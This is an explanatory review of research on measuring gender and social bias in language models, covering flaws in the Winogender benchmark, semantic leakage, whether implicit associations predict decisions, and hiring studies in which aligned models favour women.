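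Blodgett and colleagues consider stereotyping harmful in its own right, and they don't require every study to prove an effect on jobs or loans. They want researchers to say that stereotyping is itself a harm instead of relying on imagined consequences, and to state explicitly which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

The coreference tests, Winogender and WinoBias, also don't measure how often wrong links cause harmful errors in the programs that use them. A program that summarises news, for instance, might attribute a female manager's decision to her male assistant, which would misrepresent her and mislead readers.

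### Faults in Winogender

*WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) found that Winogender needed repairs because a system could get some pairs of sentences right without understanding them. In one pair, a counselor tells a patient something about the counselor, and a patient tells a counselor something about the patient. The pronoun refers to the first person mentioned in both sentences, so a system that always picks the first person gets both right.

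The pronouns were also unbalanced. Of the 120 sentence templates, 89 used subject forms such as "she", 27 used possessives such as "his" and only 4 used object forms such as "him". The new version, WinoPron, has 120 templates for each form. It also adds the gender-neutral pronoun "xe", for a total of 1,440 sentences.

Nine models scored about 10 points lower on average on WinoPron than on the old sentences. The model that did best on the old sentences fell from 97.5 to 88.8. Faults in the old sentences had inflated the scores, but part of the drop comes from the new material, because every model did worse on object pronouns.

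Gautam and colleagues separated bias from general weakness by counting a model as biased only if it solved a pair of sentences with one pronoun and failed the same pair with another. They tested two sizes of SpanBERT, a language model trained further for coreference. Some results were familiar, such as the larger model's tendency not to link "secretary" to "he", "him" or "his". But in both sizes, the occupations that showed a bias with "she" were completely different from those that showed one with the object form "her".

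This makes findings about single occupations doubtful, including the one about managers. If a model had a stable, belief-like association between women and an occupation, the same association should appear with both "she" and "her". Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since there is only one pair of sentences for each occupation and pronoun form. The broader finding that a pronoun's gender can change the answer still holds after the repairs.

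### Associations that leak into answers

Current language models can also respond to a stereotype that has nothing to do with the person being described. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) studies this effect, which it calls semantic leakage. In an example from earlier work, a model told that a man likes yellow suggests that he drives a school bus.

Researchers tested 124 objects, places and activities with a gender association. The direct version described, for example, somebody shopping at a cosmetics store, while the indirect version described somebody only walking past one. The researchers then asked for the person's likely gender and compared the answers with those for a neutral sentence about somebody walking down the street.

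Walking past a place or object associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 items, the indirect version shifted answers 73% as much as the direct version. A WEAT-style score calculated from GloVe embeddings matched the expected gender of every item, so the associations were the familiar ones.

Chen and colleagues tested eight small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect may be different in those. The models were also asked which gender is "likely", which encourages guessing. The test clearly shows that an irrelevant detail can change an answer, but it provides little evidence about whether the same detail would change a hiring recommendation.

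### Do associations predict decisions?

The best evidence that stereotyped associations change decisions comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They adapted psychologists' association test for language models by asking a model to assign words such as "wedding" and "office" to "Julia" or "Ben". A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word went to the stereotypical person. They also asked the models to make small decisions. In one, the model described a married couple named Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management.

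Eight models showed stereotyped associations and, to a lesser extent, stereotyped decisions. In GPT-4, an increase in the association score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. These figures cover race, religion and health as well as gender. Associations measured by prompting the models predicted decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did.

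However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so after assigning "wedding" to Julia, it may have given her the wedding workshop to stay consistent. The two tasks are also very similar, which makes a correlation easier to find. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 answered only yes or no about one person. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and every time that she should study the humanities. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering can reduce the bias in the word test, so an association score can also depend on how a model is run.

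Other comparisons have found no reliable link. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) ranked seven models on three short tests, one of them based on WinoBias, and on three more realistic tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners. The model that looked least biased on a short test was the least biased on a realistic task only as often as chance would predict. The rankings mostly differed even between the realistic tasks. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but a developer couldn't have relied on the short tests to choose the least biased model for children's stories.

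*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested the link between associations and decisions more directly, using social class in Chile instead of gender. Eight recent models first estimated how likely people with certain surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. They then scored candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. Each candidate appeared several times with the same record but different surnames.

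Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames a clear advantage in the first task. Gemini 3.6 Flash favored elite surnames over common ones by 62 percentage points when assigning prestigious backgrounds, yet it scored candidates with either kind of surname almost identically. Across all eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, which is not statistically significant.

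That correlation is very imprecise with only eight models. It would also tend to be low because most of the decision effects were close to zero, leaving little variation to predict. The more useful finding is that a model can make a strong association and then not use it when it has relevant evidence about the candidate. The workshop decisions in Bai and colleagues' study gave models almost no such evidence, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

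### Hiring advice that favours women

Hiring tests suggest that gender can even affect a decision in a different direction from the stereotype. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models pairs of CVs for 177 occupations and asked which candidate to hire. Each CV stated the person's gender, and the researchers used 70,800 pairs per model to separate the effect of gender from that of education, skills and experience.

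All 20 models with alignment training, which adapts a model to human preferences, favoured women. On average, they selected a woman 13% more often than an otherwise identical man, equivalent to choosing the woman about 53 times in 100 in a direct choice between the two. The advantage was larger in better-paid occupations, the opposite of what a stereotype associating men with high-status jobs would produce.

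Alignment training increased the advantage roughly fivefold in a comparison of ten of these models with their pre-alignment versions. This fits the finding that the open model OLMo 3 wrote about female workers more often after its later training. But qualifications also had almost no effect on the earlier versions' choices, so their small gender effect may reflect nearly random choices rather than greater fairness.

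Wang and colleagues also compare the 13% with a 4% advantage for women in experiments on human employers. The comparison is rough, because those experiments counted replies to applications, whereas the models had to choose between two people.

The preference also appears outside American CVs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used a Japanese setting and found that five models gave higher average scores to candidates with female names than to equally qualified candidates with male names. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.3.

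The models can still contain stereotypes despite these results. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) found both patterns together in six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each possible answer so that other software can act on the most likely one. Across 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, five of the six models gave women slightly better chances than men. The average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points, and changing the person from a man to a woman altered between 1% and 3.5% of the final answers.

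But one of those five, IBM's granite-switch, also answered questions about gender stereotypes that the text gave no basis to answer. In 347 cases it named one of two people instead of answering "unknown", and in 76% of those it named the person who fitted the stereotype. A model's answers to stereotype questions therefore couldn't have revealed which gender it would favour in a loan decision.

Havinga also explains who could be harmed and how, as Blodgett and colleagues asked. He counts the unequal chances as a potential allocational harm, which would fall on men in five of the six models, and the stereotyped answers as a representational harm to the people they misrepresent. The makers of such models recommend acting only on confident answers, but this can make the representational harm worse. When he applied a confidence threshold to granite-switch, 212 of the 347 answers remained, and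 the stereotyped share rose from 76% to 85%.
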